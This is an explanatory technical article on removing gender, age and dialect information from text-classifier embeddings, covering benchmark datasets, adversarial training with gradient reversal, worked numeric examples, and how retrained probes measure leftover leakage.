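# Removing gender, age and other protected attributes from sentence embeddings: adversarial and gating methods, probes, and the cost in task accuracy

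## Gender and age in sentence embeddings, and what removal means

Most text classifiers have two parts. An encoder turns a text into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, and a smaller task classifier predicts the answer from that vector. The vector is called the text's sentence embedding, even if the text has several sentences. An encoder trained for one task, such as predicting a person's occupation, tends to store traces of other information in the embedding, such as the person's gender and age. Personal traits that the embedding should not reveal are called protected attributes. Removing them means changing the encoder or its embeddings so that nobody can recover those traits, while losing as little task accuracy as possible.

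Occupation prediction is the standard example. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from the web and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation. Their invented example describes Nancy Lee, a registered nurse with a degree from Lehigh University and years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes. They remove the opening sentence, which states her occupation, then delete her first name and the words he, she, her, his, him, hers, himself, herself, mr, mrs and ms. The encoder receives the remaining text, and the task classifier should predict "nurse".

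The deletions hide gender only partly. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict gender from 42,000 scrubbed biographies, with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations. On new biographies, a simple model based on which words occur was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The network relied most on "women", "husband" and "mother", but so many other words correlate with gender that deleting them all would not be feasible. Changing the embedding is more promising, because the task classifier gets all its information from it.

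### Leaked and guarded

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) provides the basic vocabulary. Here *x* is the biography, *y* is the occupation and *z* is gender. The encoder *h* maps *x* to the embedding *h(x)*, and the task classifier *c* maps the embedding to a prediction, so the whole system is *f(x) = c(h(x))*. The attribute *z* has leaked if someone can train a new classifier on *h(x)* that predicts *z* better than chance, meaning better than a guesser who ignores the embedding, and it is guarded if nobody can. This new classifier is called a probe, or an attacker in Elazar and Goldberg's paper, and leakage is the difference between its score and chance.

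If gender is guarded, no rule can predict it from *h(x)* better than chance. A task classifier that sees only *h(x)*, and never the biography, must therefore give each answer at the same rate for women and men. Suppose it instead predicted "nurse" for 6% of the women and 2% of the men, in data with equally many of each. Guessing "woman" whenever it predicted "nurse" and tossing a coin otherwise would identify gender correctly 51% of the time. That is above chance, so *h(x)* would still contain information about gender.

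Gender leakage shows that the task classifier could use gender, but it doesn't prove that the classifier does, because the embedding may carry gender in a form the classifier ignores. Elazar and Goldberg say only that such use is likely.

If a classifier fails to recover a protected attribute from sentence embeddings, that rules out only the kind of classifier that was tried. Recent work therefore specifies the kind. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the attribute does better than a constant guess. For a binary attribute, this holds exactly when the two groups have the same average embedding. A nonlinear network may still tell the groups apart, for instance if one group's vectors spread more widely around the shared average.

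The task label itself can also reveal gender. In the BIOS test data, 14.6% of surgeons are women, so an embedding that identifies surgeons perfectly necessarily carries some information about gender. He and colleagues distinguish imputation, which is what the task label alone reveals about the attribute, from conditional leakage, which is what the embedding adds among people with the same label. Their experiments use images, but the distinction applies directly to biographies. Elazar and Goldberg avoided the problem in their main experiments by balancing the data so that the task label carried no information about the attribute.

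### Blind decisions and privacy

One motive for removal is that a decision should not take the attribute into account. Elazar and Goldberg begin with the examples of credit ratings, insurance rates and hiring. Leaving gender out of the input is not enough in these cases, because free text is full of other features that predict it. Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022) call this aim "fairness through blindness" in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*. They also point out that a system sometimes needs the attribute. For example, it may need gender to handle an input about pregnancy correctly. Whether blindness makes outcomes fairer is a separate question.

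The other motive for removing attributes is privacy. Organisations increasingly share embeddings instead of the original data, and recipients can train any classifier on them. He et al. consider hospitals that share embeddings of chest X-rays for detecting a collapsed lung. These embeddings may also show whether a patient had a chest tube, which reveals past invasive treatment. For text, *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports a related attack on a language model's running memory rather than a sentence embedding. Without seeing any of the text, the attacker used a sample of 0.174% of a Qwen model's memory to estimate the ages of 300 synthetic authors. The average error was 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 for always guessing the median age.

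Privacy is a stricter requirement than blindness because it has to hold against any classifier an outsider might train, while blindness concerns only the known classifier that makes the decision.

### Four datasets and their labels

Most removal experiments use the same few datasets. A leakage score can only be as meaningful as the attribute labels it is measured against, so it matters where those datasets' labels came from.

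| Dataset | Task | Protected attribute | Origin of the attribute label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS | Name one of 28 occupations from a biography | Gender of the subject | Pronouns |
| PAN16 | Decide whether a tweet mentions another user | Gender and age of the author | Online profile, name and photograph |
| FDCL18 | Sort tweets into hateful, abusive, spam and normal | Dialect of the tweet | A statistical model of word use |
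| DIAL | Predict sentiment or a mention in a tweet | Dialect of the tweet | The same model, with census data |

De-Arteaga and colleagues collected BIOS, a dataset of biographies. They took each person's occupation from the biography's first sentence and gender from the pronouns. They consider the pronouns likely to reflect self-identification, since people often write such texts about themselves in the third person, but concede that a binary label erases people who do not fit it. The occupations range in size from 1,406 rappers to 118,400 professors.

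Rangel, Rosso and colleagues (2016) assembled PAN16, now used as a privacy benchmark, for a competition in guessing age and gender from text, described in *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016*. The intended uses were forensics, security and marketing. Annotators started from public LinkedIn profiles that linked to a Twitter account. They took age from the birth date or, more often, from the year the person began a degree. They inferred gender from the name and photograph and dropped unclear cases, and a third annotator settled disagreements. Researchers later added the mention task, for which they pick out tweets that address another user and strip the user names. Elazar and Goldberg split age into two groups, 18–34 and 35 or older, which makes chance accuracy 50%. Later papers keep the original five groups, which lowers it to 20%.

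The English part has only 428 authors, with up to 1,000 tweets each, and just six of them are 65 or older. Hauzenberger and colleagues sample 200,000 tweets and split them at random, but do not specify whether they split by tweet or by author. If they split by tweet, a probe can score partly by recognising individual people. In the competition's early round, teams trained on these tweets and then predicted the gender of other people from other social media. The best English result was 55.8%, compared with 54.0% for random guessing. The change of genre must explain part of this poor result, but it also suggests that what a probe learns about "gender" from 428 people may not apply well to others.

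The dialect labels in the last two datasets both derive from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). Blodgett and colleagues took 59.2 million tweets with location data from 2.8 million users, looked up the racial make-up of the census area each tweet came from, and averaged it for each user. They then fitted a model with one word distribution for each of four demographic categories. The model represents each message as a mixture of the four, with expected proportions set by the user's neighbourhoods. It can therefore classify a tweet from a largely Black neighbourhood as standard English if the tweet's words support that. Blodgett and colleagues call the neighbourhood figures a "rough proxy" and warn that not all African-Americans speak African-American English and not all its speakers are African-American.

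DIAL is this collection. Elazar and Goldberg kept tweets where the model's confidence was above 80% and used the two dialects as stand-ins for Black and white authors. For the sentiment task, they labeled tweets by their happy or sad emojis and then deleted the emojis.

FDCL18 originally had no dialect labels. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, had five crowdworkers judge each of 80,000 tweets. Because abuse is rare, they added extra tweets that combined strongly negative sentiment with an offensive word. At least four of the five judges agreed on 55.9% of the tweets. *HateCheck* (2020) describes a later release of 99,996 tweets, of which 53.9% are normal, 27.2% abusive, 14.0% spam and 5.0% hateful. Hauzenberger and colleagues ran the dialect model on the data and kept the roughly 62,000 tweets that scored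 above 0.5 for one of the two dialects. A dialect probe on FDCL18 therefore predicts labels that another model assigned from the tweet's wording, and these labels reflect the author's race only indirectly.

### Leakage without any removal

Elazar and Goldberg first tested how much an encoder stores about an author's gender and age when it isn't trained to predict them. They trained a small recurrent network, which reads a tweet word by word, to predict whether a tweet mentions another user, using 160,000 PAN16 tweets. They then froze the network and trained a probe on its embeddings. The probe predicted gender with 60.1% accuracy and age with 59.4%. Both attributes were split 50:50, so chance accuracy was 50%, and knowing an author's gender didn't help predict a mention.

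These numbers are high given how little there was to find. The same architecture trained directly on gender reached only 67.7%, and on age 64.8%, so the mention encoder kept well over half of the achievable margin over chance. On DIAL, direct training for dialect reached 83.9%, while the probe reached 64.5% from an encoder trained on sentiment and 71.5% from one trained on mentions. Elazar and Goldberg do not find this surprising, since the success of general-purpose embeddings depends on vectors from one task being useful for another.

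Real data are rarely balanced, so they also built versions in which one group supplied 80% of one task class and 20% of the other. The probe was trained and tested on balanced data, so it could not score well just by inferring the group from the task label. Leakage rose in all four settings, from 64.5% to 73.5% for dialect with sentiment and from 60.1% to 64.0% for gender, but only from 59.4% to 59.7% for age. Task accuracy rose in three of the four. For sentiment, it rose from 67.4% to 79.5%, presumably because the encoder could use dialect as a shortcut.

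DeepMoji, a public encoder, leaked more. It had learned from 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 emojis fits a sentence, and its developers offered it as a general tool for detecting sentiment and sarcasm. Probes on its embeddings reached 67.2% accuracy for gender, 67.1% for age and 84.7% for dialect. These results are about as good as those of the smaller network that Elazar and Goldberg had trained to predict these traits directly, and better for age. Emoji use varies with these traits, so DeepMoji's training task was less neutral than mention detection.

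The pattern largely held when the field moved to transformers, larger networks first trained on huge amounts of general text. In *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three transformers on the tasks above without trying to remove protected attributes. The table gives their probes' balanced accuracy in percent, which is the average of the accuracies for each class, so large classes do not dominate.

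| Encoder | BIOS, gender | FDCL18, dialect | PAN16, gender | PAN16, age (five groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chance level* | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| BERT-Mini | 65.7 | 92.4 | 65.4 | 40.9 |
| BERT-Base | 67.3 | 92.9 | 69.6 | 42.3 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 66.2 | 93.2 | 63.6 | 22.7 |

The dialect scores are high largely because the labels were derived from the same words the encoder reads. Some of the BIOS leakage probably comes from the probe inferring gender from occupation, since detecting "surgeon" or "nurse" is enough for a fair guess. The age score for RoBERTa-Base is an exception, barely above chance. That score also depends on the training method, because the same encoder scored 31.9% with a small trainable add-on instead of full fine-tuning.

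Small differences in such tables deserve little weight. For BERT-Base fine-tuned on PAN16 without removal, Hauzenberger and colleagues report 53.6% for age, while Masoudian and colleagues report 42.3%. Part of the gap may be because Hauzenberger and colleagues give the best result of five probes, while Masoudian and colleagues give the average of five.

Off-the-shelf embeddings also reveal gender and age. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) fed Reddit comments to MiniLM, a small public sentence encoder, and trained decision trees and logistic regression on the vectors. They report macro-F1, a score averaged over the classes, that is higher than always guessing the more common group by 0.25 for gender and 0.24 for being under 25. This baseline makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. On evenly split classes it scores 0.33, so a gain of 0.25 means a score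 of about 0.58, while random guessing scores 0.50. They also evaluated only the forums that had looked promising in earlier runs.

In several of these cases, the encoder adds little to what the words already reveal. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined probes that read a user's age and gender from the chat model Llama-2-Chat-13B with accuracies of 0.98 and 0.94. A classifier that used only short sequences of words and letters, without a language model, reached 0.98 and 0.92. The cues can be indirect. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) found that a word-based classifier could predict patients' demographic group from machine-written clinical summaries at above-chance accuracy, even though the summaries rarely named the group. The likely cues were other illnesses, medications and social history, much of which a clinical summary has to keep.

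## Training an encoder against an adversary

One way to keep gender out of a sentence embedding is to train the encoder alongside a second classifier, the adversary, which predicts gender from the embedding. The adversary is trained to improve its predictions, and the encoder is trained to make them worse. Even when the adversary ends up no better than chance, a new probe has usually found some information about gender still in the embedding.

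### The min-max objective

The method came to text from image recognition. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) used it for domain adaptation, in this case using labelled pictures from one source and unlabelled pictures from another to train a classifier that works on both. Ganin and Lempitsky added a classifier that guesses which source a picture comes from, and trained the rest of the network to make that guess fail, so that the task classifier would rely on features common to both sources. This raised accuracy from 57.5% to 81.5% when they trained on plain handwritten digits and tested on digits blended with colour photographs.

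Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, trained the adversary to predict a personal trait instead of the picture's source. In one experiment, the task was to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the adversary predicted the person's gender. They also proved a bound that explains why this should help. The gap between a classifier's rates of positive decisions for women and men cannot exceed a measure of how well the best adversary can tell the two groups apart. The bound holds only if the adversary could have learned the classifier's rule.

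With *h*, *c*, *y* and *z* as before and *adv* for the adversary, the usual objective is:

min over *h* and *c*, max over *adv*: L(*c(h(x))*, *y*) − λ · L(*adv(h(x))*, *z*)

L is the loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. The encoder and the task classifier lower the first loss. The adversary lowers the second loss, which raises the whole expression because that loss is subtracted, while the encoder raises the second loss. The weight λ sets how much removal counts relative to the task. The task term is essential because without it, the encoder could defeat any adversary by giving every text the same vector.

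Ideally, one would retrain the adversary to its best after every change to the encoder. Edwards and Storkey considered that unrealistic and instead alternated between one small update to the adversary and one to the encoder. They offer no guarantee that this converges. The encoder gets only a weak training signal if the adversary is too good, and an uninformative one if the adversary is too poor. They tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above 90% and pausing the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%, which sometimes improved results.

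### Gradient reversal

Ganin and Lempitsky found a way to update the encoder and the adversary in one ordinary training step. Training moves each weight a small step, scaled by the learning rate, against its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if the weight increased. The network computes gradients backwards from the output, so the gradient of the adversary's loss passes through the adversary before it reaches the encoder. A gradient reversal layer between the two leaves the embedding unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. No real function behaves like this, and Ganin and Lempitsky call the layer a "pseudo-function".

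If the embedding is one number, *h = wx*, a single update can be computed by hand. The encoder's only weight is *w*, and the input *x* is 1 for biographies of women and −1 for those of men. The adversary has one weight, *a*, and gives the probability of "woman" as σ(*ah*), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) turns any number into a probability. The task classifier also has one weight, *c*, and gives the probability of "nurse" as σ(*ch*). Let *w* = 1, *a* = 1, *c* = 0.5 and λ = 1, with a learning rate of 1. The next text is the biography of a female nurse.

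1. **Forward pass.** The embedding is 1. The adversary gives "woman" a probability of σ(1) = 0.731, and the task classifier gives "nurse" σ(0.5) = 0.622.
2. **Adversary and task classifier update.** With the standard loss, the gradient for each classifier's weight is its predicted probability minus the correct value, 1, times *h*. That is −0.269 for the adversary, so *a* rises to 1.269. It is −0.378 for the task classifier, so *c* rises to 0.878. Both classifiers have improved.
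3. **Reversal.** The adversary sends back a gradient for the embedding of −0.269 × 1 = −0.269, because a larger *h* would make "woman" easier to predict. The reversal layer turns this into +0.269. The task classifier sends back −0.378 × 0.5 = −0.189, which does not pass through the layer.
4. **Encoder update.** The two gradients add up to 0.080, so *w* falls from 1 to 0.920, and the embeddings of women and men move closer together.

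Without the reversal, *w* would have risen to 1.458. If λ had been below about 0.70, the task's gradient would have been the larger one, and the update would have pushed women and men further apart.

Early in training, the adversary predicts poorly and its signal is mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raised λ gradually, setting it to 2/(1 + e^(−10*p*)) − 1, where *p* is the fraction of training completed. λ is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through.

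### A failing adversary and a successful probe

Elazar and Goldberg applied gradient reversal to the tweet encoders whose leakage they had already measured. The encoders were one-layer LSTMs that produced 300-dimensional embeddings. The adversary and the later probe had the same design, with one hidden layer of 300 units. The data were again balanced, so chance accuracy was 50%.

During training, the adversary's accuracy dropped to about 50% and fluctuated there, as intended. For sentiment and dialect, it was 49.0% after 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a probe on the same tweets, and the probe reached 56.0% on the same development tweets. They give the gap as 5.0 points instead of 7.0, apparently because a classifier that is right 49% of the time is as informative as one that is right 51% of the time.

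| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, without → with adversary | Probe accuracy, without → with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, dialect | 67.4 → 64.7 | 64.5 → 56.0 |
| Mention, dialect | 81.2 → 81.5 | 71.5 → 63.1 |
| Mention, gender | 77.5 → 75.6 | 60.1 → 58.5 |
| Mention, age | 74.7 → 72.5 | 59.4 → 57.3 |

The adversary reduced leakage in every case, but by widely varying amounts. It removed 59% of the above-chance leakage for dialect in the sentiment encoder, but only 16% for gender and 22% for age. For gender and age, the encoder lost about as many points of accuracy on its task as the probe lost on the attribute.

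One possible explanation is that the encoder overfitted, learning to hide dialect only in the tweets it was trained on. Two further tests suggest that this is not the full explanation. On 166,000 new tweets, the dialect probe reached 59.7%, although later researchers disputed how far such leakage generalises. Elazar and Goldberg also trained probes on 90% of the encoder's training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. If the encoder had hidden the attributes perfectly in those tweets, the probes should have scored about 50%, but they scored between 58.1% for gender and 64.3% for dialect in the mention encoder.

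To locate the remaining dialect information, Elazar and Goldberg swapped parts between a leaky encoder and a well-protected one. Probes reached 67.8% accuracy on the leaky recurrent layer with the protected word vectors, and 59.3% on the protected recurrent layer with the leaky word vectors. Most of the leakage therefore came from how the network combined words. The word vectors also contributed, possibly because of rare words. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment ten times and picked out the tweets that at least nine of the ten probes classified correctly. Words found only in these tweets were significantly rarer than words found only in tweets on which the probes split evenly. A rare word used mostly by one group appears too seldom for the adversary to change its vector much.

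### How the adversary can lose while the attribute stays

The one-number embedding shows how this can happen. Suppose we leave out the task classifier and train on equal numbers of women and men, starting again from *w* = 1 and *a* = 1. Three updates take *w* to 0.73, then 0.37, then −0.17. Women now have negative embeddings and men positive ones. The adversary's weight has meanwhile grown to 1.61, so it mislabels everyone. Its accuracy is 0%, but a new probe would reach 100% because the embedding still separates the two groups perfectly. Further updates make the adversary's weight negative too, its accuracy recovers, and the cycle repeats. With very small steps, *a*² + *w*² stays constant, so the weights circle around the solution at zero without reaching it. With larger steps, they spiral outwards.

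The circling isn't limited to the example, although a task classifier and a real embedding complicate the picture. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, analysed gradient reversal as a game between three players: the encoder, the task classifier and the adversary. Because each player lowers its own loss, instead of all three lowering a single loss as in ordinary training, the weights can end up in periodic orbits. They showed that gradient descent with a reversal layer can lose its guarantee of converging to a local equilibrium unless the learning rate stays below a certain bound. Replacing gradient descent with Runge–Kutta methods, which evaluate the gradient several times per step to follow curved paths more accurately, made training more stable and improved accuracy by up to 3.5% with less than half the iterations. Their goal was domain adaptation, so these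 results don't measure how much gender information a probe would recover.

Embeddings with hundreds of dimensions create another problem, because the adversary's gradient acts on the features the adversary is using at that moment. The encoder can weaken those features and leave the same information in others, which the adversary must then learn to use while the encoder keeps changing. A probe is easier to train because its embeddings stay fixed. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) reports a failure of this kind, in which the encoder and adversary got stuck in local minima and the adversary trained alongside the encoder performed badly. It argues that a weak adversary gives the encoder poor gradients, so a classifier trained afterwards can still recover the attribute. A later proof shows that adversarial removal can leave features of the attribute in place.

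### Wider, heavier and more numerous adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by widening its hidden layer from 300 units to up to 8,000, by raising λ from 1 to up to 5, and by training several adversaries at once from different random starting weights so that each might find a different trace of the attribute. The table gives task accuracy followed by probe accuracy for some of these settings.

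| Setting | Sentiment, dialect | Mention, gender | Mention, age |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adversary, 300 units, λ = 1 | 64.7 / 56.0 | 75.6 / 58.5 | 72.5 / 57.3 |
| 500 units | 64.1 / 56.7 | 73.8 / 58.1 | 71.4 / 54.3 |
| 8,000 units | 65.0 / 57.1 | 75.7 / 55.4 | 71.9 / 59.8 |
| λ = 5 | 50.0 / – | 73.6 / 56.5 | 69.0 / 53.2 |
| Five adversaries | 63.8 / 54.8 | 74.3 / 54.1 | 70.1 / 55.7 |

Five adversaries gave the lowest leakage for dialect and gender, and λ = 5 gave the lowest for age. No setting brought all three attributes to chance, and the results follow no steady trend. For age, 500 units reduced leakage, but 8,000 units left slightly more than training without an adversary. Results vary so much between neighbouring settings that a gain of one or two points may be luck.

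Stronger adversaries also destabilised training. At λ = 5, the sentiment encoder's accuracy stayed at chance (50%). With five adversaries, task accuracy stayed at chance for five epochs before it began to rise, and with ten it never rose. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) reports the same instability outside sentence encoders, where poorly chosen training settings make the method diverge quickly. Elazar and Goldberg also tried restarting the adversary at intervals, training it for a while before letting it influence the encoder, adding hidden layers and randomly switching off parts of the embedding. None of these changes improved on the methods in the table, and neither did combining those methods.

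The remedies did worse on the unbalanced version of the sentiment data, which had an 80/20 split between dialect groups. A single standard adversary cut the probe's accuracy from 73.5% to 60.6%, while sentiment accuracy fell from 79.5% to 76.8%. Every wider adversary and every other value of λ either left more leakage or prevented the encoder from learning. With two adversaries, the probe's accuracy was 70.8%, much higher than with one. Five adversaries reduced it to 58.6%, but sentiment accuracy fell to 71.5%. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because once dialect is removed, the encoder can no longer use it as a shortcut for predicting sentiment.

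### Adversaries that must differ

Using several adversaries helps only if they learn different features. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, argued that different random starting weights don't ensure this, because the adversaries still tend to learn similar features and end up acting like a single adversary. They added a penalty, the difference loss, which compares the hidden layers of each pair of adversaries on the same tweets. The penalty is zero when the two adversaries' features are orthogonal, meaning they don't overlap. If the penalty is weighted too heavily, training makes the adversaries more different but worse at detecting the attribute.

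Han and colleagues tested three such adversaries on DIAL tweets, with the 80/20 imbalance in the training data and a balanced test set. They kept the DeepMoji encoder fixed and trained two layers on top of it. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten runs. The gap in the second column is the percentage-point difference between the dialect groups in the share of truly positive cases that the classifier gets right.

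| Method | Sentiment accuracy | Gap between groups | Probe accuracy for dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6 ± 0.1 | 31.8 ± 0.3 | 85.6 ± 0.2 |
| One adversary | 74.3 ± 0.4 | 13.0 ± 3.8 | 84.3 ± 1.0 |
| Three ordinary adversaries | 74.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 3.5 | 85.3 ± 0.5 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5 ± 0.3 | 8.4 ± 1.8 | 84.5 ± 0.5 |

The difference loss made the predictions more even and roughly halved the variation between runs. It had almost no effect on leakage, even though the probe was only linear. Leakage was 84.5%, far above the 50% expected from guessing, although the paper's introduction describes it as close to the lower bound. Han and colleagues concede that none of the methods they tested provides meaningful privacy. They partly blame the fixed encoder and conclude that adversarial training would have to change the pretrained model itself. Task accuracy rose here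 because the test data were balanced, which put a classifier that had learned to use dialect as a shortcut at a disadvantage.

### Adversarial Scrubber

Another weakness of gradient reversal is that it rewards the encoder for making the adversary wrong. If the adversary is always wrong about a two-class attribute, reversing its predictions recovers the attribute exactly. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, instead rewarded making the adversary uncertain. Their system, Adversarial Scrubber, inserts a small two-layer network, the scrubber, between BERT and the task classifier, and the adversary takes the scrubber's output as input. Training alternates between improving the adversary and updating BERT, the scrubber and the task classifier together. The second step lowers the task loss and raises the entropy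 of the adversary's prediction, which is highest when the adversary gives every class the same probability.

They also tried a loss that penalises any probability the adversary gives to the correct class. With two classes, it failed as in the one-number example. The scrubber learned to make the adversary choose the opposite class, and a probe could still recover the attribute. They therefore used this loss only on a dialogue dataset with three gender labels. There, combining it with the entropy loss lowered the probe's F1 score to 29.8, compared with 33.3 for guessing and 49.5 without the entropy loss.

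On PAN16, the results look much better than those of Elazar and Goldberg. The scrubber cut the probe's margin over chance from 18.5 to 0.8 points for gender and from 10.1 to 4.7 for age, and mention accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. On DIAL, the margin fell from 31.2 to 8.2 points, and sentiment accuracy fell from 76.4% to 72.9%. Elazar and Goldberg's five adversaries left a smaller margin on DIAL, 4.8 points, but their LSTM leaked less than half as much as BERT before adversarial training. A system with separate adversaries for age and gender protected both attributes fairly well at once, with probe F1 scores of 53.8 and 54.4.

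The method protects only the scrubber's output. Probes on BERT's own embedding, one step earlier, still reached F1 scores of 62.3 for gender and 62.4 for age, so an organisation that wanted to share embeddings would have to share the scrubber's. On BIOS, removal lowered the probe's F1 score for gender only from 62.3 to 57.1 and left its score for occupation at 99.9. Other BERT classifiers reach an accuracy of about 82% on BIOS, so this was probably an easier version of the task, which makes the results hard to compare with others.

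Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also prove that their system converges without leaking the attribute, under these conditions:

- The adversary's loss is a convex and smooth function of its weights, so it has no misleading local minima.
- Training starts from a state in which the scrubber's output contains no information about the attribute, for example because it is always zero, and the adversary always predicts the largest class.
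- Training converges.
- The adversary is strong enough to predict the attribute from the scrubber's output as accurately as possible.

The proof shows that, at convergence, the adversary's loss is no lower than that of always predicting the largest class. Since no classifier could do better than the adversary, none can recover the attribute. But the proof's conditions are hard to meet. A linear adversary has a convex loss but misses nonlinear traces of the attribute, while a deeper one can detect them but its loss is generally not convex. BERT also starts with a lot of information about gender, and adversarial training often fails to converge. The proof therefore describes an ideal case and does not explain the good PAN16 scores.

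*Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) develops a related entropy loss, but tests it on face images and tabular data.

### Attempts since 2025

*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, still describes adversarial removal as potentially unstable, sensitive to the adversary's capacity and often incomplete. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) repeats Elazar and Goldberg's finding outside text. The adversary became steadily less accurate during training, but a logistic regression trained afterwards recovered much of the attribute. Despite these problems, researchers still use plain gradient reversal on text encoders, as *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) does with RoBERTa.

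In *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025) replaced the adversary with a measure of dependence. They first train a network to predict gender, then train the occupation classifier with a penalty on how strongly its hidden layer depends on the gender network's hidden layer. The penalty is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to match another. It compares the joint distribution of the two hidden layers with the one they would have if they were independent.

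On BIOS texts that still contained gendered words, a probe recovered gender from the ordinary BERT-based classifier with 98.0% accuracy. The Wasserstein penalty lowered this only to about 96.5% at the strength Leteno and colleagues recommend, which they chose to make predictions fair. At 100 times that strength, the probe's accuracy fell to 77.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points between runs, and occupation accuracy fell from 82.3% to 81.2%. With an adversary trained together with BERT, the probe's accuracy was 88.6%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The comparison isn't exact, because the Wasserstein method left BERT unchanged, but it suggests that the penalty can remove more gender information than the adversary, and more consistently.

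They also tested embeddings from a much larger model built on Mistral-7B, though not with the stronger penalty. Leakage was still 89.1% (standard deviation 8.0 points) with an ordinary adversary and 86.2% when they also rebalanced the training data, so better embeddings did not solve the problem. The Wasserstein method was far more consistent (standard deviation 0.4 points), but mainly because it removed almost nothing. The probe scored 97.8%, compared with 97.9% for the untreated classifier.

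Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, compared gradient reversal with deleting names, pronouns and titles. They trained networks on embeddings from nine public models to score 24,000 synthetic CVs, using past scores that were biased by gender. In their main ranking test, they took the 100 best candidates by unbiased scores and measured the gap between the share of these men and the share of these women that each network also ranked in its top 100. On the original biographies, gradient reversal narrowed this gap for all nine models, for example from 54.5 to 21.2 points with RoBERTa. On biographies without the gendered words, it narrowed the gap for five models and widened it for four. Deletion alone gave a smaller gap than gradient reversal on the original texts for eight of the nine models. They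 conclude that adversarial training can complement deletion but cannot replace it. They did not train new probes on the networks after gradient reversal, so the study does not show how much gender information the adversary removed.

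## Measuring what is left with retrained probes

After removing a protected attribute, researchers train new probes on the embeddings to measure how much of it is left, rather than relying on the adversary's score. The result still depends on the type of probe, the measure of accuracy and whether the same people wrote the training and test texts.

### The procedure

Most studies follow these steps:

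1. Finish training the encoder and freeze its weights.
2. Run every text through the encoder and store the embeddings with their attribute labels.
3. Train a probe to predict the attribute from the training embeddings alone, without access to the texts or the encoder.
4. Test the probe on the embeddings of held-out texts.
5. Repeat with new random starting weights for the probe and with new training runs of the encoder, then report the mean and the spread.

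Masoudian and colleagues used a version of this test that was standard in 2023 and 2024. They trained each encoder three times and trained five probes on each of the resulting encoders. Every probe was a two-layer network trained for 30 epochs, and they reported the average balanced accuracy. Repeating the probe training shows how much the attack's success varies by chance, while repeating the encoder training does the same for the removal.

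Average probe accuracy is a fair way to compare removal methods, but it understates the privacy risk, because an attacker who trains five probes can check them on labelled data and keep the best one.

The choice of training texts also matters. Elazar and Goldberg reused the encoder's training tweets, which they describe as the worst case for an attacker. Their dialect probe did better on new tweets.

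### Balanced accuracy and chance

Suppose a test set has 1,000 tweets from five age groups of very different sizes. The table uses invented numbers to compare a constant guess of "35–49" with a probe that has learned a little about age.

| Age group | Tweets | Constant guess, correct | Probe, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 60 | 0 | 6 |
| 25–34 | 320 | 0 | 128 |
| 35–49 | 430 | 430 | 258 |
| 50–64 | 170 | 0 | 34 |
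| 65 and over | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Plain accuracy** | | 43.0% | 42.6% |
| **Balanced accuracy** | | 20.0% | 26.0% |

The probe's accuracies for the five groups are 10%, 40%, 60%, 20% and 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 26%. The constant guess has a balanced accuracy of only 20%, because it is always right for one group and always wrong for the other four, even though its plain accuracy is slightly higher than the probe's.

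A guesser that ignores the embedding has an expected balanced accuracy of one divided by the number of groups, whatever their sizes. Chance is therefore 50% for two genders and 20% for five age groups. For example, if a guesser answers "35–49" 70% of the time and "25–34" 30% of the time, its expected accuracy is 70% for the first group, 30% for the second and 0% for the other three, which averages to 20%.

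Masoudian and colleagues used a gate module to remove gender and age information from BERT-Base embeddings on PAN16. Retrained probes then scored 55.3% for gender and 21.3% for age, compared with 69.6% and 42.3% without removal. Chance is 50% for gender and 20% for age, so the module removed 73% of the margin over chance for gender and 94% for age. The remaining 5.3 points for gender are more than ten times the standard deviation of 0.5 points, so they are unlikely to be noise. The remaining 1.3 points for age are only about twice the standard deviation.

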